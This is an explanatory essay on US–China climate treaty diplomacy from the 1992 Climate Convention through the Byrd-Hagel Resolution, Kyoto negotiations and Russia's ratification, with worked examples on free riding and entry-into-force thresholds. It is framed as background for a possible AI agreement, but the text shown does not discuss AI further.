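# US–China climate diplomacy from the Byrd-Hagel Resolution to joint Paris Agreement ratification, and its lessons for an AI agreement

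## Who must cut emissions, and how a climate treaty comes to bind states

Since the early 1990s, the United States and China, the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, have bargained over who must limit emissions and whether either will do so without the other. For much of that time, the United States objected to treaties that bound it but not China, while China argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should act first. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against signing such a treaty, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which was adopted that December. In 2014 the two governments announced their climate targets together, and in 2016 they joined the Paris Agreement on the same day. The United States has since left it twice, the second time in January 2026. This history is relevant to proposals for an AI agreement that each country would accept only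 if the other did.

Kyoto and Paris both rest on an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (the Climate Convention, or UNFCCC), which opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in June 1992. Its objective is to hold greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, though the treaty gives no figure for that level (United Nations, 1992).

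Article 4 requires every party to count its emissions, publish the count and run a national programme against climate change. It places further duties only on the 35 states and the European Economic Community listed in the treaty's Annex I. Annex I covers the industrialised countries and eleven states, including Russia and Ukraine, that were then moving from communism to a market economy. These parties committed to adopting policies that limit emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Those outside the former Soviet bloc are also listed in Annex II, and must provide developing countries with money and technology.

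Every other country counts as a developing country. That includes China, and in the 1990s it also included South Korea, Singapore and Mexico, because Annex I is a list of names with no income or emissions threshold. The parties can amend the list only "with the approval of the Party concerned", though a country outside it may volunteer for the Annex I duties at any time. A country therefore doesn't have to change groups, however rich it becomes or however much it emits.

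### The case for different duties, and the case against

Differentiation gives countries different duties according to their responsibility and means. The treaty phrase for this is "common but differentiated responsibilities". The parties justified it in the preamble on the grounds that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, that emissions per person in developing countries were still low, and that developing countries' share would have to grow to meet their needs. In Article 4 they added that development and ending poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities". The parties therefore concluded in Article 3 that developed countries "should take the lead".

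A country of a billion people who emit 2 tonnes each has the same total emissions as a country of 100 million who emit 20 tonnes each. Equal percentage cuts would look even-handed, but they would leave each citizen of the smaller country with ten times the allowance of each citizen of the larger one indefinitely.

The objections were about the future. Chuck Hagel, the Nebraska Republican who chaired the Senate's hearings on the subject in June 1997, objected to leaving out countries like China, "whose emissions will soon eclipse our own". China's emissions passed those of the United States about a decade later. His colleague Craig Thomas of Wyoming feared for trade and jobs, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). If American factories must pay to cut emissions and their foreign competitors need not,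 production may move abroad, and global emissions may then fall by less than the treaty promised, or even rise. Thomas also said developing countries already accounted for over half of greenhouse gases. That figure is hard to reconcile with what the parties had agreed in the convention's preamble five years before, but his argument about competition does not depend on it.

Both camps expected emissions in developing countries to grow a great deal. The Convention's drafters thought poor people were owed that growth, while the senators thought it meant a treaty without China could not work. The Convention's phrase "take the lead" implies that others will follow, but the text sets no date or income level at which they must. *Global Climate Change*, a briefing for Congress (Morrissey 1996), recorded the complaint that a developing country had no path into Annex I as its economy and emissions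 changed. Timothy Wirth, who led on climate at the State Department, favoured some form of "graduation". His department also defended the two groups on practical grounds, arguing that light duties drew developing countries into counting and reporting their emissions, and that rich countries needed those counts to judge how far they themselves had to cut.

The senators' worry reflects a general problem called free riding, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without making any of one's own. Emissions cuts are prone to it because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Suppose there are five identical countries, and a cut costs the country that makes it 10 and brings each of the five a benefit of 3. If all five cut, each gains 5 (15 less 10). If only four cut, the fifth gains 12 at no cost. A country that cuts alone loses 7. Each country is therefore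 better off by 7 if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do. If all five follow that reasoning, each gains nothing, when each could have gained 5 if they had all cut.

The calculation treats the countries as identical, but defenders of differentiation deny that they are. They argue that a poor country that has added little to the problem and keeps its promises is not free riding. Even if that country has the better claim to emit, its emissions still warm the planet and its factories still compete with those in countries that must cut.

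### The Berlin Mandate

*Global Climate Change Treaty* (Fletcher 1998), another congressional briefing, explains that by 1995 it was clear that major economies, including the United States and Japan, would miss the 1990-level aim, which was not legally binding. The parties held their first conference in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April that year, and had to decide whether to negotiate something stronger and which countries it should apply to.

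The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports daily on UN negotiations, recorded the states' positions. China said that most states were not ready to negotiate a protocol at all, that it could not accept new categories of countries, and that new commitments for developing countries were inappropriate. India wanted a protocol that bound only Annex I countries. The small island states, which had the most to lose from rising seas, had drafted a protocol of this kind, under which developed countries would cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005 and other countries would take on no new commitments. Australia argued against limiting action to one group, and New Zealand wanted the developing countries with the largest emissions to help lead the reductions. Germany took a middle position. Its delegate said that others could be expected to take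 on commitments "at an appropriate time" only if industrial countries agreed to cut their emissions.

Oil exporters also resisted, and the bloc of developing countries deadlocked. India then regrouped 72 developing states without the oil producers and put forward a paper that became the basis for the talks. On the last night, according to IISD's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995), the developing countries sat in one room and the rich countries of the OECD in another, while the conference president, German environment minister Angela Merkel, shuttled between them until they agreed at six in the morning.

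The result was the Berlin Mandate, a set of instructions for the next round of negotiation. The talks were to finish in 1997 and set numerical emission limits for Annex I countries, for dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020. They were to "not introduce any new commitments" for developing countries, while reaffirming the duties those countries already had. The mandate covered only that round, but it determined that the Kyoto Protocol would set new limits only for Annex I countries, more than two years before anyone signed it. American negotiators in the OECD room had gone along with the mandate.

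Many in Congress thought the mandate was flawed because it perpetuated different duties for different groups of countries, Morrissey reported in October 1996. By then US negotiators were also stressing that they were likely to support a medium- or long-term goal only if all countries, including developing ones, took part. The Senate formally stated the objection in July 1997.

### From signature to binding force

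Adopting the text of a treaty does not bind any state. States normally join in two steps, signing and then ratifying, which a United Nations handbook on treaty clauses sets out. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join later. Until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not join, its only duty is to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies, which it does by depositing a formal document with the treaty's keeper, usually the UN Secretary-General. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same legal effect as ratification, and a state that never signed can join by "accession". The gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws they need.

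Even then, the duties may not have started. A treaty begins to bind the states that have joined it when it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own rule for when that happens. The Climate Convention's rule was 90 days after the 50th ratification, which fell on 21 March 1994. A protocol to the Convention is a separate treaty with its own rule, and only the Convention's parties can join it. A country can therefore belong to the Convention and stay out of the Kyoto Protocol, as the United States did.

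In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate, where two thirds of the senators voting must consent before the president may ratify. If all 100 vote, 34 can block ratification. The Climate Convention went through this process very quickly. President George H. W. Bush signed it in Rio on 12 June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The Senate consented on 7 October, and he signed the instrument of ratification on 13 October. In his statement, in the archive of the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1992), he called the United States the first industrialised nation to ratify.

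The other route is the executive agreement, which binds the country internationally without that Senate consent. *International Law and Agreements*, a legal guide for Congress (Mulligan 2023), cites estimates that more than 90% of US international agreements have taken this form. The president's authority may come from an act of Congress, an earlier treaty that the Senate approved, or the president's own constitutional powers. Barack Obama's administration joined the Paris Agreement by this route, using a newer legal argument that some scholars also defend. Under this argument, a president needs no specific authorisation if existing law already lets the executive carry out the agreement, no statute has to change, and Congress has not expressly objected. Critics reply that every agreement must rest on the Constitution, a ratified treaty or an act of Congress. No court has settled which agreements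 must go to the Senate.

This limits what negotiators can put in an agreement. Whatever the agreement is called, it can bypass Congress only if the United States can carry it out under existing law. A president can also issue a joint statement with another government that is not legally binding and relies on political pressure alone.

The Senate's consent does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. The Convention allows a party to withdraw on a year's notice, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* lists such a notice from the United States, dated 27 February 2026.

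### Three ways to make one state's duties depend on another's

A state that fears free riding can try to make its own duties depend on what other states do, at any of three distinct points. A fishing treaty among three invented countries, Arvia, Belmora and Corvia, can serve as an example.

A condition on joining is a state's refusal to join a treaty unless a particular other state joins or accepts duties. For example, Arvia's parliament might declare that it will not ratify a fisheries treaty until Belmora has. This condition is part of Arvia's domestic politics and does not appear in the treaty. If Belmora's parliament declares the same about Arvia, the two states can only join together. Once both have joined, the condition is met, and it gives Arvia no protection if Belmora then overfishes.

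States can put a condition in the treaty itself, through its entry-into-force rule. Under a share threshold, for example, the fishing limits might begin only when countries with at least 60% of the catch have joined. Corvia can then ratify early at little risk, since it has no obligations until enough others have joined. But the threshold determines only when the treaty starts. If members later leave and the total drops below 60%, the treaty normally stays in force for those who remain.

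After that, a condition on performance applies, under which a state's duties lapse if another state stops carrying out its own. If Belmora exceeds its quota this season, Arvia is not bound by its quota next season. This condition works only if somebody measures Belmora's catch and both sides believe the number.

Under Article 4.7 of the Climate Convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver the promised money and technology. The clause is loose and specifies no sum. Annex I countries have no comparable condition, so their duty to limit emissions does not lapse if China's emissions rise sharply.

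A share threshold can also give a single country a veto. With threshold T, a state with share s can block alone if 1 − s is below T, which makes it a blocking state. In a hypothetical example, Arvia has 45% of the catch, Belmora 35% and Corvia 20%.

| State | Share of catch | Left without it | Blocks at 60%? | Blocks at 70%? | Blocks at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | 45% | 55% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
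| Belmora | 35% | 65% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corvia | 20% | 80% | No | No | Yes |

At 60%, only Arvia can block the treaty alone, though Belmora and Corvia can still block it together because Arvia's 45% is not enough. A higher threshold makes early joiners surer that their rivals will have joined when the duties begin, but it also lets more countries delay the treaty. Negotiators write such rules so that the most important states take part from the start. The United Nations handbook warns that these rules normally delay a treaty. The 1996 nuclear test ban is an extreme case, since it cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. But the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer avoided delay. It required at least eleven ratifications, from parties with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals concerned, and met these conditions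 in time for its target date of 1 January 1989.

The veto also depends on what the rule counts. If the fishing treaty had counted only the catch of Arvia and Corvia, Belmora's share would have been zero, and it could neither have blocked the treaty nor helped it meet the threshold. China was in that position under Kyoto, whose share threshold counted only the emissions of Annex I countries. The Paris Agreement's threshold counted all countries' emissions, including China's.

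## The Senate's condition of July 1997

The Byrd-Hagel Resolution, formally Senate Resolution 98, is named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel. They introduced it on 12 June 1997, and by the day of the vote 65 senators, including the two of them, had sponsored it. Hagel wanted the Senate's views on record before negotiators met in Bonn the week after the vote to work on the Kyoto text.

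The resolution had no legal force. It expressed "the sense of the Senate", the opinion of one chamber of Congress. The House of Representatives did not vote on it and the president did not sign it, so Bill Clinton remained free to sign any treaty his negotiators agreed to. The Senate's real power would come later, if he asked it to consent to ratification. Frank Murkowski, an Alaska Republican and a cosponsor, conceded that the resolution was not binding, but he expected American negotiators to use it to tell other governments what a treaty needed in order to pass. Byrd justified the resolution by citing the Constitution, under which presidents make treaties with the Senate's "Advice and Consent". He thought senators had too often let themselves be limited to consent.

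### The text, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) declared that the United States "should not be a signatory" to certain agreements under the Climate Convention. Its sponsors hoped to change the ongoing negotiations. The resolution covered any protocol "or other agreement", whether concluded at Kyoto "or thereafter", and had no expiry date. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, which sent the resolution to the floor by voice vote, confirmed in its report that the conditions also applied to later agreements. The resolution is not limited to treaties that need the Senate's consent, so its wording also covers executive agreements.

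The condition about developing countries applies only if an agreement would "mandate new commitments" to limit or reduce emissions for Annex I countries, so an agreement with no mandatory limits for these rich countries would not trigger it. Otherwise, the agreement must also mandate "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" emissions for developing countries "within the same compliance period".

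The word "new" meant that developing countries' existing duties, such as counting and reporting their emissions, would not be enough. "Specific" and "scheduled" ruled out general or undated promises. But the senators set no size for the commitments, and "limit" is weaker than "reduce". A developing country that emitted 100 million tonnes a year and was heading for 200 million by 2010 could promise to stay below 170 million. Its emissions could still rise by up to 70%, but it would have accepted a limit. Byrd allowed for this when he told the Senate that he did not want to choke off development in Mexico or China, that the first steps could be modest, and that he wanted a commitment that China would "grow in a smart way".

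The text is also unclear about which developing countries must act. In the preamble, the senators applied the label "Developing Country Parties" to all 129 countries outside Annex I, grouping South Korea with Gambia. They did not specify in the operative clause whether all of these countries had to act or only the largest.

The phrase "within the same compliance period" is the hardest to interpret. Senators read it both as requiring developing countries to start limiting emissions when rich countries did and as requiring them only to start before the period ended. Under the second reading, if a treaty's period ran for ten years, a developing country's limit could begin in the eighth year.

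Under a separate condition, the United States should not sign an agreement that "would result in serious harm to the economy of the United States". The word "or" joins the two conditions, so an agreement fails if it breaks either one, and a treaty that did serious harm would fail even if it set strict targets for China. The senators gave no figure for serious harm and did not say who would judge it. The preamble mentions job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs, but any climate treaty might cause some of those.

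Finally, if an agreement needed the Senate's consent, the president should send with it a detailed account of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out, and an analysis of what it would cost. The Senate made this demand because, by Hagel's account, the administration had promised an economic model for more than a year, and a week before the vote Janet Yellen, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, admitted that the effort had failed.

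### The debate of 25 July

The Senate allowed two hours for the debate on a Friday morning. According to the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas complained that his colleagues wanted to catch their planes at noon.

Hagel doubted there was a problem to solve. He called the science "inconclusive and contradictory" and cited 18 years of satellite data that showed slight cooling. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat who managed the other half of the debate time, replied that satellites measure the air thousands of feet up, where natural variation is larger and ozone loss has a cooling effect. Surface thermometers, he said, showed clear warming.

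Hagel's other argument, that factories and their emissions would move abroad, did not depend on the science. He quoted a draft study of six industries, including steel, chemicals and cement, prepared for the Department of Energy. It predicted that constraints on rich countries alone would mainly "redistribute output, employment, and emissions" to countries outside the treaty. Murkowski cited its estimates that 20% to 30% of the basic chemical industry could move to developing countries over 15 to 30 years, American steel production could fall by 30%, and every primary aluminium plant in the country could close by 2010. Byrd also found the study worrying, but he called it preliminary and its bleakest results a worst case.

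Hagel also added a date to his earlier warning about China, saying he expected its emissions to pass those of the United States by 2015. His point about factories supported bringing China into a treaty, but his doubts about the science were a reason to have no treaty at all.

Byrd accepted that the climate was changing and that people were probably part of the cause. He thought the evidence was strong enough to justify acting at once. He objected to the Berlin Mandate's exemption for developing countries, which he called a "blunder". He expected coal use to grow by 111% in China and 22% in the United States between 1995 and 2015, when China would burn 42% of the world's coal. He argued that China should accept commitments before it built its new plants, because refitting a dirty power station costs more than building a clean one.

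Byrd called the resolution a "treaty enhancer" at Hagel's hearing on 19 June, in testimony reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), and said each country's commitments should be "of a pace and kind consistent with their industrialization". In July he repeated that he did not want to kill the treaty, but he promised to help kill one that left developing countries "off the hook".

Kerry had not cosponsored the resolution, because he worried that the phrase "within the same compliance period" might make any treaty impossible. He had an amendment ready, but after talks with Byrd's staff he decided not to offer it and instead told the Senate how he understood the phrase. In his reading, developing countries would have to make a legally binding commitment by a fixed date and begin to act while the United States was acting. A country that lacked the money or technology could take two, three,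 five or more years longer to reach its goal, as long as it made a good-faith effort.

Byrd did not adopt all of this. He reserved the right to speak for himself, and near the end he corrected Kerry, who had said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd answered that the resolution was inconsistent with it and that he had meant it to be. Kerry then amended his statement. In the same speech, Byrd rejected the State Department's plan to conclude a protocol at Kyoto first and discuss limits for developing countries afterwards. He said a promise "to only negotiate at a later date" was unacceptable.

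### How one text drew 95 votes

The resolution passed 95–0. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists five senators who did not vote, three of whom were cosponsors. The senators who voted for it disagreed about whether there should be a treaty and about what they were asking of developing countries.

| Senator | Wanted a binding treaty? | What developing countries would have to do |
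|---|---|---|
| Robert Byrd (Democrat) | Yes, if it bound developing countries too | Accept binding targets suited to their level of development, starting in the same period |
| John Kerry (Democrat) | Yes | Commit by a fixed date and begin to act, with extra years if they needed them |
| Joseph Lieberman (Democrat) | Yes | Take on numerical targets before the period ended, after rich countries had started |
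| Trent Lott (Republican) | Only if all nations took part | Follow the same regulations at the same time as the United States |
| Jon Kyl (Republican) | No | Accept the same timetable, though he feared this would let them choose easy targets |

James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican and a cosponsor, said he would vote against the treaty whatever happened. Kyl complained that the text was ambiguous, since some people thought it required identical targets and dates while others thought it required only identical dates.

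More precise wording would have lost votes. Kerry, Lieberman and Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico would have had reason to oppose a resolution that required developing countries to accept the same targets as the United States, and Kyl and Lott would have had reason to oppose one that only required slower growth in emissions. The committee reported the resolution without amendment, and nobody changed it on the floor. Instead, Byrd addressed his colleagues' concerns in prepared exchanges. When Bingaman asked whether the resolution called for identical commitments, Byrd said that it did not, and he gave the same answer to a similar question from John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican. Those senators could then vote yes and cite Byrd's answers, while others could vote yes based on a stricter reading.

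It also helped that the resolution was not binding, so a senator who voted for it could later vote either way on a treaty. All senators had an interest in being consulted, and even the administration found it hard to object. Max Baucus of Montana reminded the Senate that Timothy Wirth of the State Department had called Byrd's text "largely on the button" before another committee. Supporters of a treaty could believe that the resolution strengthened the American negotiators. Patty Murray of Washington, who wanted a treaty, thanked Byrd for strengthening them.

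Outside the Senate, business and organised labour were on the same side, which was unusual. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, estimated that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. According to an article Hagel placed in the record, the federation's executive council thought an agreement could not work unless it bound developing countries to the same commitments as the United States, which was a stricter position than Byrd's. Jerry Jasinowski, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, testified that domestic restrictions would drive investment to developing countries and do little or nothing for the environment. Democrats who depended on union support and Republicans close to industry were therefore hearing similar warnings.

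Farm groups went further. The American Farm Bureau Federation and 17 other organisations wrote to Clinton in November 1996, asking him to withdraw his support for binding limits until more scientists agreed that the limits were justified. They too objected to the exemption for developing countries, but removing it would not have satisfied them. On the other side, Greenpeace had protested by dumping barrels of coal and oil on the steps of the Capitol.

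The economic estimates deserve some caution. Wendell Ford of Kentucky spoke of 600,000 lost jobs a year, while the article in Hagel's exhibit gave a total of 250,000. Hagel and the article also cited the same consultancy, Charles River Associates, for different claims. According to the article, the firm found that national output would be 3.3% lower. Hagel said it found that growth would be 1% lower each year and later 3% lower, which would do far more damage over a decade. Nobody could estimate the treaty's cost, because its targets had not been set and the administration had not yet proposed its own.

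The 95 votes are good evidence that the Senate would have rejected a treaty without commitments from China, but weak evidence that it would have approved one with them. If China had agreed only to slow the growth of its emissions, Byrd might have been satisfied, but Inhofe would still have voted no and Kyl very probably would have too.

### Clinton's "meaningful participation"

Clinton announced the American position for Kyoto on 22 October 1997, in a speech at the National Geographic Society that Kerry had printed in the Congressional Record (1997) the next day. Clinton said the United States would accept a binding target of returning to its 1990 emissions between 2008 and 2012, and would go below that level in the following five years. He wanted countries to be able to trade emission allowances, and firms that paid for cuts abroad to receive credit at home. He also proposed up to $5 billion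 in tax cuts and research spending over five years.

Clinton then said the United States would take on no binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort". This condition resembled the Senate's but was looser in two ways. It covered only "key" developing nations, not every country outside Annex I, and "meaningfully participate" need not mean accepting specific, scheduled or even binding commitments. Clinton did not say which countries he meant or what they would have to do.

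Senators debated the president's position on 23 October. In his remarks in the Congressional Record (1997), Hagel said that it fell "woefully short". His best evidence was a statement that the American negotiator Mark Hambley had issued in Bonn that week. Hambley described the US proposal as consistent with the Berlin Mandate because it imposed "no new substantive commitments on developing countries now". Such commitments would come from talks after Kyoto, which was the plan Byrd had rejected in July. Hagel's complaint that developing countries would not have to meet the same obligations as the United States was weaker, because Byrd had told Bingaman that the resolution did not require this. Hagel also made a weaker charge that Clinton was bypassing the Senate by saying that the country could not wait for ratification before it acted. Clinton had said this while introducing his plans for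 cuts at home.

Kerry maintained that Clinton was "completely within the framework" of the resolution. The resolution required "the protocol or other agreement" to bind developing countries, and Kerry argued that a second agreement could do this even if the Kyoto text did not. But the phrase most naturally means the agreement that the United States is about to sign. Kerry also accepted that any second agreement would have to set specific, scheduled reductions within the same compliance period, and no such agreement was in prospect. Hagel therefore had the better reading of the text, although Clinton could still have met the resolution if his negotiators had returned from Kyoto with dated limits for China and other developing countries.

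That was unlikely. On the day of Clinton's speech, China and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, proposed that rich countries cut their emissions by 15% by 2010 while developing countries remained exempt. Craig Thomas of Wyoming feared that the final treaty would fall somewhere between that proposal and Clinton's. Murkowski did not expect a compromise. He said the two sides had "the makings of a train wreck" because developing countries would not join a treaty that set binding limits for them, and the Senate would not ratify a treaty without those limits.

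## The Kyoto Protocol without the United States, 1997–2005

Delegates met in Kyoto from 1 to 11 December 1997, negotiating through the last night. The Annex I countries agreed to binding limits on six greenhouse gases, averaged over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Together they aimed to bring their emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level. The United States accepted a limit 7% below 1990, the European Community 8%, and Japan and Canada 6%. Russia and Ukraine could emit as much as they had in 1990, Australia 8% more and Iceland 10% more. China and the other developing countries had no limits.

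The 7% cut went further than Clinton's October offer to return to the 1990 level, but it was a smaller concession than it appeared. Fletcher reported that by 2008–2012 the United States would probably have to emit 20% to 30% less than it otherwise would have. But the treaty also gave credit for "sinks", such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide. Officials estimated that after counting these, the domestic cut would be only 2% to 3% below 1990, and they expected to buy part of that abroad. In January 1998, Robert Byrd complained that the administration had still not produced the economic analysis to show how 7% became 3%.

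The Americans could plan to buy reductions abroad because they had won that argument. The treaty let rich countries trade emission allowances with each other and earn credit by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The second arrangement, the Clean Development Mechanism, gave developing countries a role in the treaty without limiting their emissions.

### Why developing countries could not volunteer

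The American delegation had also suggested that developing countries take on a different type of target, such as a limit on how fast their emissions grew. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), the delegation told them that countries that volunteered could gain money and technology by selling allowances.

Raúl Estrada, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, had drafted an article that would have let a developing country volunteer for an emissions limit and propose its own level and dates. Developing countries could already volunteer for the Annex I duties under the Climate Convention, but they would then have had to aim for their 1990 emissions by 2000, which Estrada thought most could not do.

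China and the Group of 77 wanted the article deleted because they suspected that voluntary limits would become binding. They had some grounds for this. The United States had proposed that the parties agree by 2005 on binding limits for every country. On 5 December New Zealand proposed talks on binding limits for all but the poorest countries, to apply after 2014. Forty-six delegates spoke about New Zealand's plan, and most of those from developing countries strongly opposed it. The European Union had named Mexico and South Korea as likely volunteers, and both objected to being singled out.

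On the last night 27 delegates spoke about Estrada's article, 14 broadly against it and 13 broadly in favour. Samoa's delegate, who spoke for 36 small island and coastal states, was among those in favour. The parties to the Climate Convention had never agreed on a voting rule, so they needed consensus. Estrada declared that there was none and struck the article out. Later that morning the Argentine delegate asked to discuss voluntary limits another time. The United States supported her, and China and Saudi Arabia objected.

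Developing countries were therefore divided. Argentina and the island states wanted a way to volunteer, while China opposed one even for others. After the deletion, a developing country willing to satisfy the US Senate also had no convenient way to put its limit into the treaty.

### The American signature and Bush's rejection

In a speech on 29 January 1998, Byrd said that Kyoto met neither of the Senate's two conditions (Congressional Record, 1998). He was plainly right about developing countries, and he described China's answer as an unambiguous "no". But he conceded later in the speech that nobody yet understood the treaty's effects well enough to judge whether it would harm the economy. He saw "virtually no chance" that two thirds of the Senate would approve the treaty.

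Byrd remained open to a deal. He repeated that developing countries could move at their own pace if their commitments were binding and fell within the 2008–2012 period. He did not define what would be enough, but said "we will know it when we see it". The administration had already decided not to send the treaty to the Senate until developing countries made meaningful commitments, and spent 1998 seeking them.

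The United States promoted voluntary targets in meetings with several developing countries. China refused. China and India also kept the subject off the agenda of the next UN climate conference, in Buenos Aires in November 1998, according to *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* (Schaefer and Antonelli, 1998). That paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticised the treaty. At the conference, Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, announced that his country would voluntarily accept a binding target. Kazakhstan also offered to take on a limit. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on 12 November, within 24 hours of Menem's announcement.

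With help from American advisers, Argentina then spent a year designing a target linked to emissions per unit of economic output. Such a target allows emissions to grow with the economy. A country's total emissions can rise by 17% even if it keeps a promise to cut emissions per unit of output by 10%, provided its output grows by 30%. Argentina's emissions were too small for its pledge to ease the Senate's worry about competition.

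A statement in support of the signature, reproduced in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *U.S. and Kyoto*, argued that signing gave the United States the credibility to shape the rules on emissions trading while placing no obligations on American companies. Schaefer and Antonelli wrongly called it a "blank check", arguing that three quarters of the parties could later amend the treaty over American objections. An amendment to the treaty's main text would bind only the parties that accepted it, and nobody could change a country's emission limit without its written consent. They had a stronger point when they asked why a treaty good enough to sign was not good enough to send to the Senate. Congress had already barred the Environmental Protection Agency from spending money on rules to implement Kyoto.

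George W. Bush opposed Kyoto in his 2000 presidential campaign, but he also promised a law to limit carbon dioxide and three other pollutants from American sources. In March 2001 he rejected the treaty, writing that it "exempts 80 percent of the world", including China and India, and "would cause serious harm to the US economy". These objections matched the Senate's two conditions, and he cited the 95–0 vote as proof of a consensus against it. He also dropped his promise to limit carbon dioxide at home. Several world leaders expressed shock, although Clinton had never submitted the treaty to the Senate.

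### Article 25 and Russia's leverage

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol would enter into force 90 days after it met two conditions. At least 55 parties to the Climate Convention had to join, and they had to include Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Iceland became the 55th party on 23 May 2002. The 55% threshold was harder to reach, because the United States accounted for 36.1% of the group's emissions and Russia for 17.4%.

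| Annex I countries outside the treaty | Share that remains | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 82.6% | Yes |
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 55.4% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Germany | 54.4% | No |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

The United States could not block the treaty alone, though it could have if the threshold had been 65%. Some European negotiators had wanted to prevent a US veto, according to interviews in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010). One German recalled that "we did not want to let the United States have a veto". But several Norwegian interviewees said that most people in Kyoto thought the treaty would fail if the Americans withdrew, and one called the European Union's decision to carry on a big surprise.

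Once Bush had rejected the treaty, Russia could block it alone. Australia, with 2.1% of the emissions, did not ratify until December 2007, and while it stayed out, either Japan or Germany could also have kept the total below 55% by not ratifying. But Germany ratified with the other members of the European Union on 31 May 2002, and Japan followed on 4 June. By the end of 2003 nearly all the other Annex I countries with large emissions had joined. The official table in UNFCCC (2005) gives the ratifying countries 61.6% with Russia, which means 44.2% without it. Only Russia and the United States each had enough emissions to close the gap.

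China's approval on 30 August 2002 did not bring the treaty closer to entering into force, because 55 parties had already joined and only Annex I emissions counted towards the required share.

Russia had less reason to join the protocol after the United States left. Its limit was its 1990 emissions, and the collapse of Soviet industry had taken it far below that level, so it expected to have allowances to sell. The United States would have been the largest buyer. But the American departure also made Russia's consent essential, which put Russia in a good position to ask for something else in return for joining.

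Russia obtained at least two things. In Marrakesh in 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for its managed forests, from about 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004, the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO). Vladimir Putin said at the time that the Union had met Russia halfway on the WTO, that this was bound to help Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and that Russia would speed up ratification.

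The parties wrote the forest credit into their decisions, but the evidence of a trade bargain is mainly the timing and Putin's remark. He probably linked the two issues, but this evidence does not show that either side made its promise conditional on the other's. Any bargain would have been for the EU's support rather than for WTO membership itself, since Russia did not join until 2012.

Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol on 18 November 2004, and the treaty entered into force on 16 February 2005. The United States has signed but not ratified it, according to the United Nations treaty register.

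### Did the Senate's condition keep the United States out?

The simplest explanation for why the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol is that negotiators agreed to terms the Senate had already said it would reject. That doesn't explain why they agreed to those terms. Political scientists often assume that negotiators agree only to what their legislatures will approve, and the Kyoto delegations had the Senate's conditions in writing more than four months in advance.

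Hovi and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had taken part in or observed the climate negotiations (nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans). They first asked each person an open question about why the United States had stayed out of the protocol, and only then read three explanations aloud for a response.

One explanation was that other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing. A German recalled the attitude that "parliaments pass resolutions all the time", and another said that most delegations overestimated the president's power over the Senate. Some Europeans suspected that the American negotiators were using the resolution as an excuse to get a better deal. On this account, the resolution gave the Americans some leverage over Europe, but not over the developing countries it was aimed at. The Europeans gave way on emissions trading and sinks, which the Senate had not asked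 for, while one German said that other countries dismissed the attempt to use the resolution to press developing countries as wishful thinking.

The explanation with the least support was that the Europeans preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it. If they had been content to proceed without the United States, they would have had little reason to concede so much to it.

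The explanation with the most support was that the Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made it look committed on climate. Until Vice President Al Gore arrived in Kyoto, the American delegation held out for a limit equal to 1990 emissions. Gore told it to show more flexibility, and it moved to 7% below that level. A former official said that the administration had "no strategy to move the Kyoto Protocol through the Senate", and another interviewee said that Clinton was not even thinking about sending it there.

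This explanation also drew the sharpest objections. Several interviewees thought that Clinton and Gore cared about the climate and hoped to win senators over later. The record partly supports them. After Kyoto, the administration courted developing countries and set up a White House task force to build support at home. According to one Norwegian, it also tried in The Hague to negotiate a weaker agreement that the Senate could ratify. If Gore had only wanted to blame the Republicans, he could have sent them the treaty and let them vote it down.

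The interviews have limits as evidence. They took place in 2007 and 2008, after the outcome was known, and some interviewees had reason to shift the blame. No interviewees came from China or any other developing country. All three explanations also assume that the Senate would have rejected Kyoto. They address why negotiators made a treaty that could not pass, but not whether commitments from China would have allowed it to pass.

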